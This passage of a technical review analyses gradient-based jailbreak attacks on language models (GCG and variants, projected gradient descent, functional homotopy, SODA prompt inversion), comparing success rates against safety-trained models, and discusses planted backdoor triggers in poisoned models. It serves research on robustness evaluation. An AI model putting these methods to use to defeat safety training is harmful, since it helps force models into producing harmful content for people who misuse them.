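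A later study, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025), complicates the claim that almost every token matters. The researchers removed tokens one at a time instead of replacing them. In both optimized and natural prompts, one token had an outsized effect and most others had little. The most influential token was often punctuation at the end. In one optimized prompt, removing the final full stop changed the divergence by 16.2, while removing each of the next two most influential tokens changed it by 2.8 and 0.7.

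Both findings can be true. The 2023 experiment covered only the first six positions, so it would have missed the final token of a longer prompt. It also compared optimized prompts with natural ones instead of ranking the tokens within each prompt. A token in an optimized prompt can matter little compared with the final full stop and still matter more than a typical word in a natural prompt.

If most tokens in a working suffix are filler, the search space is effectively much smaller than $10^{90}$. Suppose only five particular positions matter. They allow about $3 \times 10^{22}$ combinations, and each combination that works does so with about $10^{68}$ fillings of the other positions. The loss would then be nearly flat in most directions, because a swap at a filler position would neither help nor hurt. This is a different problem from local minima. Both studies looked at prompts that imitate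 ordinary ones, so the number of positions that matter in a jailbreak suffix is still unknown.

### Whether larger models are rougher

Tan and colleagues claim that roughness grows with model size. They attacked three models with GCG and had GPT-4o judge the replies. One set of requests came from AdvBench, and GPT-4o wrote the other set, which asks for harmful code. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

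| Requests | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 62.6 | 39.9 | 4.0 |
| Harmful code | 66.1 | 63.4 | 12.3 |

They suggest that larger models resist the attack "likely because their target loss landscapes are more complex and highly non-convex". They inferred this from failed searches and didn't measure the landscape. Each attack tested only 20,000 suffixes (100 trials in each of 200 rounds), about 8% of the original GCG budget, so the failed searches may only have needed more time.

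The three models come from three developers, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of other differences, including safety training. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning can include a judgement on whether the request is harmful. A suffix that makes an agreeable opening more likely may no longer work after that reasoning.

Size does not explain other results well. In the ablation by Wang and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 99.5% of requests to Mistral and Vicuna, which each have seven billion parameters, far more than the two small models in the table. The search was longer and the judge different, but the loss of a seven-billion-parameter model is clearly not too rough for GCG. In the gradient-prediction experiment, where the number of rounds was equal, GCG succeeded on 49.4% of HarmBench requests with Qwen2.5-3B but on 5.0% with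 Qwen3-4B, although the two models are close in size and come from the same developer.

The success rates for harmful code support the same conclusion. Between the two small models, success falls by 23 points on AdvBench but by only 3 on code, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. If the larger network just had a rougher loss, we would expect it to hinder both searches. The difference is easier to explain if Llama's safety training covers AdvBench-style requests better than requests for harmful code.

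To isolate the effect of model size, researchers would need to attack models from one family, with the same safety training, using the same number of forward passes for each. Success rates alone would not show whether larger models have a rougher loss or are only harder to attack for another reason. To distinguish the two, researchers would also need to repeat runs from the same start and count how many single-token swaps still lower the loss when a search stalls.

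## Corrected gradients and gradual relaxations

A proposed improvement to prompt search can also test why the search is difficult. If removing one suspected cause while changing nothing else makes the search succeed more often, that cause probably contributed to the difficulty. But most improvements change several things at once, so we have to work out which change produced the gain.

### Weakening part of the gradient

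In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed only the way GCG computes its gradient. They took their idea from attacks on image classifiers whose weights are secret. In those attacks, the attacker computes a gradient on a substitute model. This gradient differs from the target's, and researchers had found ways to reduce the mismatch. Li, Guo and colleagues treat the token gradient as a similarly inaccurate guide to the effects of real token swaps.

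Each of the two modules in a transformer layer, attention and a block of neurons, adds its output to the residual stream:

$$z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m)$$

Here $z_m$ is the vector that enters module $m$, and $R_m$ is what the module computes. The gradient therefore flows backwards both through the module and through the skip connection, which passes $z_m$ on unchanged. The correction multiplies the gradient from the module by $\gamma = 0.5$ and leaves the gradient from the skip connection unchanged.

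The effect grows with depth. A suffix token can influence the target loss by many routes through the network, and the correction multiplies the contribution of a route through $k$ modules by $0.5^k$. In Llama-2-7B, which has 64 modules, a route through ten of them is scaled down 512 times as much as a route through one, so the corrected gradient mostly reflects the short routes.

The table gives the match rate, the percentage of requests for which the model's output matched the target phrase exactly. All searches ran for 500 rounds on 100 requests from AdvBench.

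| Search | Trials per round | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, original settings | 512 | 60 | 58 | 95 |
| GCG, small batch | 20 | 54 | 37 | 73 |
| Small batch, module gradient halved | 20 | 72 | 52 | 93 |
| Small batch, both corrections | 20 | 87 | 62 | 94 |

On Llama-2-7B, halving the module gradient raised the match rate from 54% to 72%, a gap of two to three standard errors. Scaling it by any factor from 0.3 to 0.9 helped. Weakening the skip connection's gradient instead, which favours the long routes, reduced the match rate to 0%, so not every change to the gradient helps.

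The corrected gradient is a less exact slope than the original, because the true slope includes the full module gradient. The correction can therefore only worsen estimates for tiny changes to the embedding. But it improves the choice of whole-token swaps, which is good evidence that the size of the swap was causing errors.

Li, Guo and colleagues looked inside the network for the reason and found that, after 100 rounds of GCG, the gradients from the two branches partly cancelled each other in most blocks. Kramár and colleagues had traced errors in linear estimates to a similar cancellation. Halving the less reliable term would limit the harm from this cancellation.

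Li, Guo and colleagues tried to show that the module gradient is less reliable than the skip connection's, but their experiment doesn't show which gradient is more accurate. They replaced the vectors on one of the two branches with those from a prompt with an altered token, and the loss changed much more when they replaced the skip connection's vectors. The comparison is uneven because the skip connection carries the embedding and everything that earlier modules have added, while the module branch carries only one module's output.

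### Where the linear estimate breaks down

The second correction replaces the gradient at the first target token's position in the middle layer with the vector that the starting suffix produced there minus the vector that the current suffix produces. Gradient descent then pushes the vector further in the direction the search has already moved it. This correction alone raised the match rate on Llama-2-7B to 70%, and both corrections together raised it to 87%. An earlier version that replaced the gradient at every position lowered the rate to 44%.

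Li, Guo and colleagues used a correlation measurement to help choose the position. They took a suffix from a GCG run, changed its tokens at random several times, and recorded the loss and the internal vectors each time. Then they projected each layer's vectors onto the gradient at that layer. Apart from a constant, this projection is the linear estimate of the loss, so its correlation with the true loss shows how well a linear estimate works from that layer onwards.

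For whole layers of Llama-2-7B, the correlation exceeded 0.8 after the 14th of 32 layers. A linear estimate therefore predicted the effect of real token changes fairly well in those later layers, with larger errors in earlier ones. This fits Nanda's expectation that linear estimates do worst near the start of the network.

They also looked at single positions in the middle layer. At the suffix tokens, the projection had almost no correlation with the loss, perhaps because attention had already moved most of the relevant information to later positions. The gradient did better than the direction of past movement at the last token of the prompt, but worse at the target tokens.

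They did not compare the corrected token gradient with the true loss change for single swaps, so their claim that it ranks tokens better rests on the success of the search. The small-batch searches also depend unusually heavily on the ranking because they shortlist four tokens per position instead of 256. This leaves 80 possible swaps per round, and the search cannot recover from a bad shortlist.

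On Mistral, both corrections together matched GCG with its original settings, so better proposals and more trials were roughly interchangeable. On Llama-2-7B, the corrected search did much better than GCG, even though GCG used 25 times as many trials. The reason is unclear, since testing 512 swaps exactly should make up for a good deal of inaccuracy in the proposals. Li, Guo and colleagues did not report results for the corrected search with 512 trials, which would show whether it keeps its advantage at GCG's usual number of trials.

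### Penalizing distance

*Faster-GCG*, first released in 2024 and since revised with models from 2026, adds a penalty for distance to the token gradient:

$$\text{score}_i = \langle g_t, W[i] \rangle + \lambda\, \lVert W[i] - v_t \rVert$$

A lower score is better. Li and colleagues set $\lambda = 10$ for every model.

In the worked example above, the gradient ranked token B ahead of the better token A, which lies in the same direction at a quarter of the distance. Along that direction, the predicted fall and the penalty both grow in proportion to distance, so A moves ahead of B only when $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the length of the gradient in the example. At $\lambda = 10$ the ranking is C, A, D, B, which is almost the true order of A, C, D, B.

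The penalty fixes the example only because $\lambda$ is large enough. Along a given direction, it always selects either the nearest token or the furthest. A penalty on the squared distance could select one in between, and in this example, with the right weight, it would reproduce the true loss exactly. With a fixed $\lambda$, the balance between the two terms also shifts during a search, because the gradient's length changes.

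The published algorithm also builds its shortlist from the ordinary gradient and uses the penalty only to reorder the tokens on it. With all four example tokens and a shortlist of two, it would keep B and D, which both raise the loss, and reordering them could not bring back A.

Li and colleagues measured the reordering directly. They ran a search with a one-token suffix for 100 rounds and, every tenth round, compared the predicted order of the 64 shortlisted tokens with the order of their true losses. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement was 0.044 for the plain gradient and 0.285 with the penalty. The plain gradient's score is barely distinguishable from zero, which fits Cardoso and colleagues' observation that a token's rank within the shortlist barely predicts whether a swap will help. However, the 640 comparisons seem to come from a single search, and a one-token suffix is an unusual case.

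*Faster-GCG* makes two other changes. It draws trials mostly from the top of the reordered shortlist instead of evenly, and it never tests the same suffix twice. The cleanest test of the penalty compares runs on Llama-2-7B that both include these changes and differ only in the penalty. Adding it lowered the average final loss from 0.347 to 0.268 and raised the attack success rate from 59.2% to 66.0%.

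Without the ban on repeats, the other two changes gave a loss of 0.563, worse than the 0.350 of plain GCG. This is probably because the search alternated between two tokens, as it did with a short shortlist in the worked example. Concentrating the trials on a few candidates makes this more likely, and keeping a record of past suffixes prevents it.

### Filtering by direction

Xu and colleagues start from the same formula as Li and colleagues but draw nearly the opposite lesson. At each position, TAO-Attack takes these steps:

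1. Compute the angle between each possible swap and the downhill direction.
2. Keep the $k$ tokens with the smallest angles.
3. Draw trials from these at random, with a strong preference for the largest predicted fall in loss.

Among tokens at similar angles, the last step favours the most distant ones. In the worked example, A and B have an angle of zero, C has a slightly larger angle, and D has a much larger one. If the filter keeps three tokens, it correctly removes D. But at the temperature that Xu and colleagues use, B is then drawn about 92% of the time. The direction filter makes this mistake worse than it is in GCG, which draws evenly from its shortlist and would have chosen B a third of the time.

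The two remedies can still both help in a real model. In terms of the angle, the earlier limit on how far a useful downhill swap can go is

$$r^* = \frac{2\,\lVert g_t \rVert \cos\theta}{u^\top H_t\, u}$$

The distance penalty favours swaps shorter than $r^*$, while the direction filter raises $r^*$ itself by favouring swaps with a large $\cos\theta$. In thousands of dimensions, almost no token lies exactly downhill, so better angles can help more than the two-dimensional example suggests.

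Xu and colleagues also prove that a step lowers the loss on average under certain conditions. With their settings, the largest predicted fall in loss at a position must exceed 2.8, equivalent to making the target phrase 16 times as likely. The guarantee is therefore of little use for the small improvements that make up the later part of a search.

Their ablation tests the filter separately from the rest of the attack. GCG succeeded on 55% of requests to Llama-2-7B, and this didn't change when its trials were sampled with the same preference for large predicted drops in loss. Adding the filter raised success to 65% and reduced the average number of rounds from 687 to 620. Switching to a loss that also penalizes refusals, and dropping a special target phrase, then raised success from 65% to 100%. Most of TAO-Attack's advantage therefore comes from its change of objective rather than its method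 of ranking tokens.

All the success rates in this ablation are multiples of 5%, which suggests that Xu and colleagues used 20 requests. If so, the filter's gain of ten percentage points amounts to two requests. The filter also added ten points in I-GCG, so the effect may well be real, but these samples are too small to show its size.

### A comparison with equal trials

The 2026 version of *Faster-GCG* compares these methods on newer models, giving each search 500 rounds of 64 trials. The table shows success rates in percent. Li and colleagues tested the ten suffixes with the lowest loss for each request and averaged the harmfulness scores from two judges. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with those from other studies.

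| Search | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 58.2 | 47.7 | 80.6 | 64.5 | 77.9 | 65.8 |
| TAO-Attack | 68.9 | 50.1 | 83.6 | 56.6 | 74.5 | 66.7 |
| Faster-GCG | 66.0 | 54.2 | 81.4 | 67.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |

The gains are largest on Llama-2-7B, the model on which most researchers developed their methods, and small or negative on the two newest Llama and Qwen models. A version called Faster-GCG++ averaged 78.1%, but it places a 40-token string before the request, so its extra success doesn't come from the gradient.

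With 64 trials per round on Llama-2-7B, GCG reached a loss of 0.350 and Faster-GCG reached 0.268. When Li and colleagues raised the number of trials to 512, the losses were almost equal, at 0.247 for GCG and 0.244 for Faster-GCG, with success rates of 65.5% and 67.2%. GCG could therefore largely compensate for its inaccurate gradient by using more forward passes. This suggests that using distance to correct the ranking reduces the computation the search needs but does not improve its final result much.

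### What rounding does to a mixture

Another approach is to stop swapping tokens and optimize mixtures of them in small steps, as GBDA does. The difficulty then moves to the end, when the program has to turn each mixture into a real token, usually the one with the largest weight. The rounding loss is the rise in target loss that this causes:

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{rounded suffix}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{mixture})$$

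In the worked example, suppose the vocabulary contained only the current token, at the origin, and B, at $(2,0)$. A mixture of three quarters of the current token and one quarter of B sits at $(0.5, 0)$, where the loss is the lowest in the relaxed space, 0.25 below its starting value. Even if the optimizer finds this point, the whole improvement is lost because rounding the mixture gives back the current token.

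Rounding moves a mixture further when its weight is spread more evenly across tokens. For an even mixture of $S$ tokens, the squared distance to the nearest one-hot vector is $1 - 1/S$, which is 0 for one token, 0.5 for two and 0.9 for ten. Rounding also changes all 20 positions at once, so interactions between positions add to the error.

### Projected gradient descent

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, adapted the standard attack on image models to mixtures of tokens. Each step goes as follows:

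1. Compute the gradient at the current mixtures and move all of them downhill.
2. Project each one back onto the set of probability vectors. This subtracts a constant from every entry and sets negative entries to zero, so most tokens drop out.
3. Push the remaining weights away from an even spread, using $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ as the measure of spread.
4. Round every position to its heaviest token, compute the true loss of the result, and save it if it is the best so far.

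The second and third steps limit the rounding loss. In one run on the Falcon-7B model, they reduced the number of candidate tokens at each position from about 65,000 to about 10. The last step keeps the program from ever having to rely on a mixture whose rounded version is bad, but it doesn't reduce the rounding loss.

On Vicuna-7B, this attack succeeded on 87% of requests within 60 seconds, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. Geisler and colleagues judged success by checking for refusal phrases. With 100 requests, the gap between 87% and 83% could be due to chance, and the conditions favoured their method. They tried 128 configurations of it on Vicuna, using 50 of the 100 test requests. They also attacked 25 requests in parallel and divided the time among them. GCG ran at 0.3 rounds per second, so it completed only about 18 rounds in 60 seconds.

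The comparison with GBDA is more informative, because both methods optimize mixtures and run at about the same speed. Part of the difference may lie in how they keep the weights positive. GBDA adjusts scores $w_i$ and turns them into weights $p_i$ with a softmax, so the gradient for a score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = p_i \Big( h_i - \sum_j p_j h_j \Big)$$

where $h_i$ is the token-gradient entry for token $i$. A token whose weight has fallen to 0.0001 receives a signal 10,000 times weaker and has little chance of returning. With a projection, a token at zero can come back in the next step.

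The evidence that limiting the spread helps is weaker. The average final loss was 0.085 ± 0.010 without the third step and 0.078 ± 0.009 with it. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the gain over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. They add that the attack sometimes needs many steps before a rounded prompt improves, and that real prompts seem much harder to find than relaxed ones. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) later combined the method with a loss based on sampled replies, and still rounds the mixtures at every step and keeps the best rounded prompt.

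### From dense to sparse

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, tie the width of the mixtures to the progress of the search. They found that the loss rose sharply when they rounded freely optimized mixtures. Their method therefore allows each position at most $S$ tokens, where

$$S = e^{\,\text{number of target tokens that the model gets wrong}}$$

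After each gradient step, the program keeps the $S$ largest weights at each position and rescales them to add up to 1. With 11 or more wrong predictions, $S$ exceeds the size of Llama-2's vocabulary, so there is no restriction. With three wrong predictions, each position may mix about 20 tokens. When the model predicts the whole target phrase correctly, $S$ is 1, so every position holds a real token and no rounding is needed.

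Hu and colleagues compared this schedule with fixed limits, which is a fairly direct test of rounding. The table gives success rates in percent on AdvBench.

| Tokens allowed per position | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1 | 29.0 |
| Always 2 | 98.8 | 62.3 |
| Always 3 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive | 99.8 | 96.2 |

On Llama-2, allowing a third token in each mixture reduced success from 62.3% to zero. Rounding loss is the obvious explanation, though Hu and colleagues do not report the losses before rounding. The same mixtures worked well on Vicuna, so the effect depends on the model. Forcing every position to hold one real token removes the rounding loss but brings back the jump between corners. This approach did badly on both models.

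With 93% of GCG's compute, the adaptive method succeeded on 96.2% of 520 requests to Llama-2, compared with 53.8% for GCG. (The paper lists 2.57 million forward passes for GCG, ten times the correct number, but the 93% is based on the correct one.) The adaptive method also optimizes 16 starting points at once and checks the rounded prompt from each at every step, up to 80,000 prompts per request. If GCG checked only its current suffix each round, it had 500 chances per request to find one that worked.

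In a harder test, the models had to reproduce 574 given strings exactly, which made lucky successes less likely. On Llama-2, the relaxed search reached 32.6%, below GCG's 41.3%. Running the relaxed search first and then giving its best suffix to GCG for up to 100 rounds reached 75.4% with two thirds of GCG's budget. The relaxed search seems to be good at finding a promising region but poor at settling the last few tokens, where single swaps with exact checks do better.

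The method's success depended on momentum as well as the schedule. Momentum adds a fading sum of past gradients to each step, and without it success on Llama-2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%. Momentum also makes the steps larger, but larger steps can't fully explain the improvement. With the usual form of momentum, a step size of 0.1 and momentum of 0.99 move the mixtures about as far in total as a step size of 10 without momentum, yet the first setting succeeded on 83.8% of requests and the second on 4.0%.

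The improvement therefore came mostly from averaging gradients from many nearby points. Hu and colleagues suggest that under the sparsity limit, the gradient at a single point may not be very helpful. ARCA similarly averages gradients over several tokens, and the second correction by Li, Guo and colleagues follows the past movement of the search. All three methods replace the slope at the current point with information from a wider area. That should help if the local slope is a poor guide to distant points, but also if the loss has many small bumps, so we can't tell from these results whether the problem is curvature or roughness.

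### Weakening the model first

Functional homotopy, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, leaves the gradient out of the token search altogether. A homotopy is a continuous transformation of one problem into another. Here the easy problem is to attack a model without its safety training, and the hard one is to attack the original. The method works in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model by ordinary gradient descent until it complies with harmful requests, and save copies along the way.
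2. Attack the weakest copy with random swaps, keeping whichever swap gives the lowest loss.
3. Use the resulting suffix as the starting point for a slightly stronger copy, and continue until the suffix works on the original model.

The gradient is reliable in the first stage because weights, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts. Neighbouring copies differ little, so a suffix that works on one should nearly work on the next.

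After 1,000 rounds, functional homotopy succeeded on 99.5% of requests to Llama-2 and 76.5% to Llama-3, well ahead of GCG in the same study. The same random search, started on the original model, reached only 37.5% and 47.0%. The benefit came late on Llama-3, where functional homotopy had succeeded on 46.0% of requests after 500 rounds and was barely ahead of GCG.

Both random searches proposed tokens in the same way, so a better token gradient can't explain the rise from 37.5% to 99.5%. A smaller space of suffixes can't explain it either. Working suffixes existed for nearly every request to Llama-2, and random swaps could reach them from a good enough starting point. This is some of the best evidence that the shape of the loss holds the search back. It doesn't show which feature of that shape is responsible, since a weakened model could help the search get past local minima or cross a flat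 region where no swap visibly changes the loss.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one set of copies on the test requests themselves, and the number of search rounds doesn't include that training. All 200 requests share the training, but it provides information that neither GCG nor the plain random search had. Fine-tuning on 8,000 other examples reduced overfitting, but the copies closest to the original model were still consistently harder to attack.

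A good starting suffix can help a lot even without weakened models. I-GCG first finds a suffix for an easy request, then starts from it on harder ones. Xu and colleagues report that it succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama-2 within 500 rounds this way, but on only 68% within 1,000 rounds when it started from a fixed string. The starting suffix may matter less on newer models. In the equal-trials comparison by Li and colleagues, I-GCG beat GCG on Llama-2 (89.6% to 58.2%) but lost to it on Qwen3.5-4B (58.2% to 77.9%). I-GCG also uses a different target phrase, so these differences may not come from the starting suffix alone.

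That comparison left out functional homotopy, both relaxations and the residual-gradient correction, so it did not test whether their large gains on Llama-2 carry over to the 2025 and 2026 models. For functional homotopy, a useful control would start the plain random search from a suffix borrowed from an easier request and give it the same number of rounds. If that search also came close to 99.5% on Llama-2, the weakened copies would be contributing little beyond a good starting point.

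## Tests on prompts known to exist

When a search finds no jailbreak, the model may be robust, or the attack may be too weak to find a jailbreak that exists. Carlini and colleagues set out these two hypotheses in 2023, after ARCA and GBDA had mostly failed against a chat model. Repeating the same attacks can't show which hypothesis is true. Running the search on a problem known to have a solution helps, because any failure there must be caused by the search.

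### Planting a solution

The idea comes from Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, who designed it for image classifiers. Researchers kept proposing defences that resisted their own attacks and then fell to someone else's better attack. To expose weak attacks sooner, Zimmermann and colleagues alter the classifier so that it is certain to have a weakness:

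1. Take an image and make many changed copies of it, some well inside the limit on how much an attacker may change and others exactly at the limit.
2. Keep every layer of the classifier except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly.
3. Run the original attack on the new classifier. Every copy at the limit is a valid solution, so a competent attack should find one.

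Eleven of the 13 published evaluations checked failed this test. In one case, the attack found a solution only 4% of the time because some layers kept updating their statistics while it ran. Fixing this bug and allowing more steps raised its success rate to 100%. The same changes lowered the defended classifier's accuracy under attack from 60% to at most 1%.

The result of such a test depends on how hard the planted problem is. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also try random changes to the image, about as many as the attack tries. For one defence, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so passing that test meant little. A test can also be too hard. Four of the improved attacks failed the planted test but broke the real defences, so an attack that misses planted solutions may still find real ones.

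### One output in a million

Carlini and colleagues left the model unchanged and found their solutions by brute force. They used GPT-2, which has no safety training. To build a test, they took a piece of text from Wikipedia, placed up to a million random token sequences in front of it, one at a time, and recorded which token the model predicted next. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always predicts "Obama", but putting "The first name [" before it can make the model close the bracket instead. They chose the rarest output, which appeared about once in a million tries, as the target.

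The attack then had to find a context that produced this target. It could change 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the test. Any context that worked counted as a pass, even if it differed from the one brute force had found. Carlini and colleagues also repeated the tests with more free tokens than brute force had needed. The table gives the pass rates in percent.

| Free tokens, compared with brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
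|---|---|---|
| The same number | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| Twice as many | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Five times as many | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Ten times as many | 30.6 | 9.5 |

ARCA missed almost nine in ten of the solutions, and still missed more than two thirds with ten times the tokens. Both attacks were clearly too weak for this task, so their failure on a chatbot is poor evidence that the chatbot is robust.

It is less clear whether the gradient helped ARCA at all. If a target appears once in a million random contexts, 118,000 random contexts have an 11.1% chance of producing it, the same as ARCA's pass rate. GCG's usual 256,000 trials would succeed 23% of the time if they were drawn at random. The comparison lacks the control that Zimmermann and colleagues recommend, a random attack with as many trials as the real one. The true frequencies may be lower than one in a million, because choosing the rarest output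 observed favours outputs that appeared by luck. Random sampling would then do worse than these figures suggest.

The tests resemble a jailbreak in that the free tokens come before a fixed piece of text, so the attack has to influence the output from a distance, as a jailbreak suffix does when the chatbot's own markers follow it. They are otherwise very different from a jailbreak, because GPT-2 is small and has no training to refuse, and the targets are harmless. The attacks are also older than GCG, which did far better than GBDA when Zou and colleagues compared them, so the pass rates can't be used to estimate GCG's.

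One in a million is also not especially rare in this search space. With 20 free tokens, that rate means about $10^{88}$ contexts work. If jailbreaks of a well-trained model are much rarer than that, an attack could pass every one of these tests and still find none. The tests show that attacks can miss solutions, but they don't establish that any prompts make aligned models produce harmful output. Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that such prompts exist, based partly on their image attacks.

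### Some solution or the planted one

Researchers can also plant a solution by training it into the model. A model with a backdoor, or trojan, produces a chosen output whenever a secret trigger appears in its input. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used Pythia models with 1,000 such triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. The entrants knew the targets and had to find the triggers.

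The competition scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's output matched the target and how closely the proposed triggers matched the planted ones. The winning version of GCG scored 0.987 on the first measure and 0.167 on the second. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on the second. So the search found triggers that produced nearly every target, but they were not the planted ones.

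A test with a planted prompt should therefore accept any prompt that works, as the GPT-2 tests do. If the organizers had scored attacks only on how well they matched the planted triggers, an excellent attack would have looked no better than guessing. The training may also have made the targets unusually easy to force, since even simple evolutionary searches that used no gradient came close to a perfect score.

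The standard GCG code scored only 0.068 on forcing the target, although it uses the same kind of token gradient as the winning version. Other details of the search evidently matter a great deal. One team found, for instance, that a search converged much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target. A failed planted test is therefore evidence only about one implementation with one set of settings, and we can't tell from it whether the gradient, the starting point or the number of trials caused the failure.

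### Recovering the exact prompt

Sometimes the original prompt is the only acceptable answer, such as when an auditor wants to know exactly which input produced a given output. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. The problem makes a convenient planted test because the researcher chooses the prompt, runs the model and hides the prompt from the search.

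In their main setting, the search also sees the model's full list of next-token probabilities. The loss is the distance between these and the probabilities that a candidate prompt gives, so it is zero for the original prompt. Their method, SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam), searches over mixtures of tokens. It keeps one adjustable score for each token at each position and repeats these steps:

1. Convert the scores into weights with a softmax, mix the token embeddings by these weights and run the model on the mixtures.
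2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores and update them with Adam, a standard optimizer that averages past gradients and rescales each step.
3. Shrink every score towards zero, by 10% in the main experiments.
4. Round each position to its highest-scoring token, run the model on the result and stop if the output matches.

Every 50 steps SODA clears Adam's averages, and every 1,500 steps it starts again from random scores.

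Skapars and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 prompts of one to ten random tokens, using TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. They gave GCG 700 rounds of 700 trials, about 490,000 forward passes, so that it would run for about as long as SODA, which had a limit of 100,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each method recovered exactly, first from the full probabilities for one output token and then from 25 tokens of output text alone.

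| Method | Full probabilities | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5 | 3.6 |
| PEZ | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| GCG | 11.8 | 1.7 |
| ARCA | 10.1 | 1.6 |

GCG scored 11.8% by recovering every one-token prompt, 18% of the two-token prompts and none of the longer ones. On the same model, SODA recovered 95.9% of the six-token prompts. The next table shows how SODA's success rate, in percent, falls with prompt length.

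| Model | Layers | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 4 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 95.9 | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 76.2 | 12.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 71.4 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36 | 99.6 | 74.1 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The two GPT-2 models have almost the same results, although one has four times as many layers. If gradient errors built up steadily with depth, SODA should have done much worse on the deeper model. SODA may avoid the problem by taking small steps, whereas a linear estimate must predict the effect of a whole token swap at once. Qwen was harder, perhaps because its vocabulary is three times as large.

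Even so, SODA fails to recover prompts of ten random tokens on most of these models, and a typical adversarial suffix has 20 tokens. It does better on ordinary text, recovering 95.7% of short passages from children's stories. With 100 parallel starts, it recovered some passages of up to 17 tokens.

### Why SODA beats GCG

The comparison with GCG tests more than relaxation, because SODA can restart more than 60 times within its limit, while this version of GCG runs once and accepts only swaps that lower the loss. GCG placed 29.1% of all tokens correctly but recovered only 11.8% of prompts in full. We would expect this if it often got several tokens right and then stalled, in which case restarts might have helped.

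A simpler method in the same study, which allows a fairer comparison, moves the input embeddings freely by gradient descent, without restarts, and rounds them to the nearest tokens. It recovered 24.6% of prompts, twice as many as GCG. PEZ also did slightly better than GCG. Both compute gradients at real tokens, but PEZ adds them up over many steps, while GCG uses each one to rank whole swaps. So with this loss, the gradient contains more useful information than GCG extracts.

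Most of SODA's further advantage comes from how it handles the scores. Its softmax relaxation alone recovered 23.4%, no better than moving the embeddings. Removing only the score shrinking lowered the full method's recovery from 79.5% to 20.0%. This is probably because, as described earlier for GBDA, a token whose softmax weight is close to zero receives almost no gradient. Shrinking the scores keeps the weights less extreme, so a token that was wrongly ruled out can return.

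### How much the output reveals

SODA's success fell from 79.5% to 3.6% with text alone. The relaxation, the optimizer and the prompts stayed the same, so the gradient's usefulness depended heavily on the loss.

The full output probabilities constrain the prompt much more than the output text does. A random ten-token prompt contains about 156 bits. Naming one output token supplies at most 16 bits, and usually far fewer because the model's output is partly predictable. In TinyStories-33M, the full list of probabilities is computed from a final vector of 768 numbers, each of which can reflect several parts of the prompt. A candidate prompt with some correct tokens may match part of this pattern, and the loss can then fall gradually as the search improves. The loss for text measures only how close each required token is to being the model's most probable output.

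Skapars and colleagues measured this effect on prompts of one to three tokens, with 1,000 steps per search. From one output token, SODA recovered 0.7% of prompts when given only the token, 34.7% when given the ten highest-scoring tokens with their scores, and 99.9% when given the scores for the whole vocabulary. Longer output helped less than the scores did, and with 100 tokens of text SODA recovered 16.7%.

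Some failures to recover the original text would still count as successes for a jailbreaker, who only needs a prompt that produces the target output. When the target was a single output token, 98% of the prompts that SODA returned were different from the original but produced the same token. With 25 output tokens, only 15% of the returned prompts were different. SODA recovered 14.8% of the originals in that setting, which implies that it found a matching prompt in only about 17% of cases, even though one always existed.

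Relaxed gradients might do better on a jailbreak, because the usual target loss differs from the text loss in these experiments. The text loss is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the required token. Early in a search, when the required token may have a probability of one in a million, making it ten times as likely barely changes the text loss but lowers the target loss by 2.3. The target loss still depends on only one probability for each target token, so it is closer to the text setting than to the setting with full probabilities.

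The results show that gradients through one-hot relaxations can find discrete prompts. SODA finds the right four tokens among about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possibilities on GPT-2 XL almost every time. But relaxation isn't the best choice for every problem. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), a discrete search was by far the best method for recovering triggers planted in Qwen3 and Flan-T5 models.

The choice of loss matters in recent trigger tests as well. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two losses on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with up to 12 billion parameters. Searches with either loss recovered a one-token trigger in every run. For a three-token trigger, one loss succeeded in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and data, and the other in 7 to 19.

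### Planted tests on aligned models

There appears to be no published planted-solution test from 2025 or 2026 on an aligned chatbot that researchers had not modified for the test. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest case, an earlier competition on modified models. The organizers trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned the training data so that each copy would comply when a secret trigger followed the request. Twelve teams looked for triggers of 5 to 15 tokens.

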